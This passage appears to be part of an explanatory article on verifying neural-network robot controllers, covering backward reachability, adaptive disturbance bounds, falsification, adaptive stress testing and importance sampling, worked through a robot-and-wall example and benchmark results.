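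The task is much easier than mapless navigation. The network receives the robot's exact position, direction and speed instead of lidar readings, and the equations of motion contain no disturbance. The proofs therefore don't show how much wheel slip or wind the robot could tolerate.

Small changes in how the network and the machine interact can reverse a result. In a pendulum benchmark, three programs proved that a network meets its target when it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth program, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found that the same network violates the target. A proof for a robot therefore needs to use the robot's actual control rate and delays.

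Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster. None of the networks has more than a thousand units. A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. Its policy was trained by reinforcement learning and has two layers of 256 units. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew so much over the 40 seconds that it was useless. JuliaReach completed a proof only with half the range of starting speeds.

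### Adding the lidar

With lidar, the model also has to predict what the robot will sense from each position it might reach. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a dozen networks to steer a small racing car from raw lidar readings. The verification methods of the time could handle about 40 lidar beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. In some physical tests with conditions similar to the model, the proofs agreed well with safe driving.

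A newer approach puts a statistical bound on the network's perception error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to a one-tenth-scale racing car. A network reads 21 lidar distances and estimates how far the car is from its intended path. *Conformal prediction* uses errors measured on sample data to choose a bound that should hold with a given probability. The bound depends on the car's state, which makes sense because a small movement can change a lidar scan dramatically. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, since the error may occasionally exceed its bound.

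### Working backwards from the collision

Working backwards from a collision finds all the states that can lead to it, so a single calculation covers every starting distance. In the wall example with $w$ within ±0.2 m, the robot can reach the wall in one step from up to 0.1 m away, in two steps from up to 0.3 m, in three from up to 0.7 m and in four from up to 1.5 m. The starting range of 1.0 to 1.2 m is within the four-step limit, so the robot can collide at the fourth step. With $w$ within ±0.1 m, the robot cannot reach the wall from any distance greater than zero.

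A neural network is hard to run backwards. A ReLU unit's output of zero, for instance, could come from any input that is zero or negative. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this problem as follows:

1. Find all states from which *some* command within the robot's limits would lead to the collision area in one step. This doesn't involve the network.
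2. Run the network forwards over this region and bound the commands it could give there.
3. Keep only the states from which one of those commands would lead to the collision area, and enclose them in a box.
4. Repeat the procedure for earlier steps.

The box must include every dangerous state, even if it also includes some harmless ones. An earlier method in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) finds states that are guaranteed to lead to a target. It is useful for checking that a robot reaches its goal, but it can miss states that lead to a collision.

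Rober, Katz and colleagues tested their backward method on a simulated ground robot controlled by a network with two layers of 10 units. The robot starts to the left of an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on its exact starting position. A forward method, which encloses all possible positions in one shape, took 0.5 seconds and raised a false alarm because the shape also covered the obstacle between the two routes. The backward method took 2.0 seconds and proved the robot safe.

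With a more realistic motion model and a network with three layers of 10 units, the backward method proved safety over nine steps. It also revealed a flaw to the right of the obstacle. The network gives the heading as an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, and both 0 and 360 mean "right". Just above a certain line, the network should output nearly 0, and just below it, nearly 360. Because its output is continuous, it passes through 180 degrees somewhere in between and sends the robot left, into the obstacle. The proof still holds because the robot starts on the other side, but it wouldn't apply if the robot started near the flaw.

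Verifying six steps of a simplified drone with six state variables, controlled by a network with two layers of 20 units, took 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour for an earlier version of the method. None of the models in these tests includes disturbances, and the networks learned to imitate hand-written steering rules. The method would need extra terms for wind or currents before it could be used to answer the question in the wall example.

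### Disturbance bounds that change over time

A fixed bound is awkward for a robot in changing conditions. If it is too small, the proof soon stops applying. If it covers everything that could happen on a long mission, the reachable sets become so large that almost no manoeuvre looks safe. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, let the bound change while the robot is operating:

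1. The program compares the robot's recent movements with the model and estimates the disturbances that would explain the difference.
2. It calculates their average $\mu_t$ and spread $\sigma_t$, and assumes that future disturbances stay within, for example, three standard deviations of the average.
3. It computes the reachable sets for the next steps, allowing for changes in the average and spread of up to $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\sigma$ per step.
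4. It issues a warning if any set touches a dangerous area, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

In the wall example, suppose the estimated bound is 0.1 m now and may grow by 0.02 m per step. If the robot starts 1.0 m from the wall, the lower limits on its distance over the next five steps are 0.55, 0.31, 0.16, 0.07 and 0.01 m, and the sixth is below zero. The robot is certain to be safe for five steps, during which it can measure the disturbance again.

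The program repeated the calculation ten times a second on a small twin-hulled boat subject to currents, wind and motor failures. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues also prove that the sets contain all the robot's future states, provided the estimates are accurate and the disturbance changes no faster than assumed. A jammed propeller could easily change the disturbance faster than that, and the sets would then be unreliable until the program had gathered enough new measurements.

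The follow-up by Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, tested the approach on the Charles River near MIT, including in a mock canal passage. An adaptive controller steered the boat with 45% to 81% less position error than a standard controller. The trials show that a boat can update its reachable sets fast enough on real water. Because the controller adjusts to disturbances by formula and wasn't trained with deep reinforcement learning, the trials don't yet show how wide those sets would be with a learned policy that avoids rocks.

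### Falsification

Researchers can also search for a crash directly, using an optimisation method called *falsification*. The program simulates a run, scores it by the robot's smallest clearance, and then changes the starting state and disturbances to lower the score. It repeats this until the robot crashes or time runs out. This resembles the gradient search for single decisions, but it varies an entire run.

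In the wall example with $w$ within ±0.2 m, the search would soon learn to start at 1.0 m and push the robot towards the wall as hard as possible at every step. Random simulation would take much longer to find a collision. If every run starts at 1.0 m and each disturbance is drawn uniformly from the range, only about one run in 10,000 hits the wall by the fourth step.

The ARCH competition includes a collision-avoidance benchmark for aircraft in which simulation quickly finds failures. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it. Every second, a network advises the pilot how to climb or descend, and the pilot picks an acceleration from a permitted range. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet of the other's altitude during the next ten seconds. CORA's results depend on the pilot as well as the network:

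| Descent rate at the start | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved safe | failure found |
| 25.5 ft/s | failure found | failure found |
| 28.5 ft/s | failure found | failure found |

At 22.5 ft/s, whether the same networks are safe depends on what happens after they give their advice. CORA found each failure in less than a tenth of a second. For most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA calculates a reachable set around that run to make sure the failure isn't a numerical error in the simulation.

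### Adaptive stress testing

The crash that falsification finds may be extremely unlikely. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely crash instead. A second agent controls the disturbances and learns by reinforcement learning, while the robot's policy stays frozen. At each step, the agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so an unusual push costs more than an ordinary one. If the run ends without a crash, the agent pays a large penalty, which may depend on how close the robot came to an obstacle. In effect, the agent tries to maximise

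$$\sum_t \log p(w_t) \quad \text{over all runs that end in a crash.}$$

Suppose the disturbances in the wall example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the robot starts at 1.0 m. The most likely way for it to hit the wall within four steps is through successive pushes of about 3, 6, 13 and 26 cm. Late pushes have the most effect because the policy corrects half of any earlier error at every step. Four equal pushes of 18 cm would also cause a crash, but they are about a tenth as likely.

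An engineer can judge whether such a sequence could happen on a real floor. However, the method relies on assumed probabilities, so it may identify the wrong sequence if large pushes are more common than the bell curve implies. It also doesn't estimate how often the robot will crash, since many less likely sequences can add up to a substantial risk.

### Importance sampling

Estimating the probability of a rare crash by ordinary simulation is slow, because an event with probability $p$ occurs about once in $1/p$ runs. *Importance sampling* makes crashes more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for this. As *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains, the program draws runs $x_i$ from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the ordinary distribution $p$, and estimates the crash probability as

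$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ ends in a crash}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If a run is 100 times as likely under $q$ as it is normally, a crash in that run counts as one hundredth of a crash.

For the wall example with equally likely disturbances within ±0.2 m, the program could draw the fourth and last push from only the worst 3 cm of the range, the third from the worst 6 cm, the second from the worst 12.5 cm and the first from the worst 25 cm. These ranges include every sequence that leads to a crash by the fourth step. One run in 24 then ends in a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0024 of a crash, which gives the correct probability of about one in 10,000. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 2,300 runs instead of a million.

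*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling for a policy on the four-legged Go2 robot. The policy fails in about 0.036% of runs, so ordinary simulation would take roughly 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. According to the paper, 50 ordinary runs on the physical robot would produce only a handful of failures. At a failure rate of 0.036%, there is a 98% chance that 50 runs would produce none, so either the physical robot fails far more often than that or the paper's estimate is wrong.

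The estimate can be far too low if the altered distribution misses an important kind of crash. The Go2 study therefore gives every possible scenario some chance of being drawn. Long runs are also difficult because the correction factor is a product over all steps, and it can vary so much between runs that a few of them dominate the result. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to convert complicated disturbances into a simpler form in which a good altered distribution is easier to find. They tested this on simulated racing cars and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

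The correction is needed to get a collision rate. For example, one can't convert the crash rates that Corsi and colleagues measured near dangerous inputs into a rate for normal driving without knowing how often a robot gets into such situations. With the correction, the same simulated runs can also provide estimates for several mixes of conditions, such as calm and windy days, as long as the altered distribution covers all of them.

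### Between the proof and the first crash

Reachable sets may fail to prove that a controller works at disturbance levels where a search finds no failures. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) found such a range for a simulated car that has to reach a goal. Reachable sets proved that the car would reach it under disturbances of up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car's acceleration, the car still reached its goal at any level below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the car may be reliable but the computed sets too large to prove it, or there may be a harmful pattern of disturbances that the simulations didn't include.

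The results therefore mean different things:

| Method | If it reports a possible crash | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets that contain all true states | may be a false alarm | the robot is safe in the model, for the starts, disturbances and steps covered |
| Falsification or adaptive stress testing | the simulated robot crashes in that run | proves nothing, since the search may have missed a crash |
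| Importance sampling | gives an estimated crash rate | the rate may be low, or the altered distribution may be a poor choice |

A simulated crash can also result from an error in the simulator, and a proof is only as reliable as its model of the robot. Someone preparing a boat for a river could publish the largest current in which the boat is proved safe and the smallest in which a search finds a crash. If these are 0.2 and 0.6 m/s, the boat can go out in a current of 0.1 m/s if the model is accurate, and should stay ashore at 0.6 m/s. At 0.4 m/s, the owner needs a tighter proof, a longer search or a test on the water.
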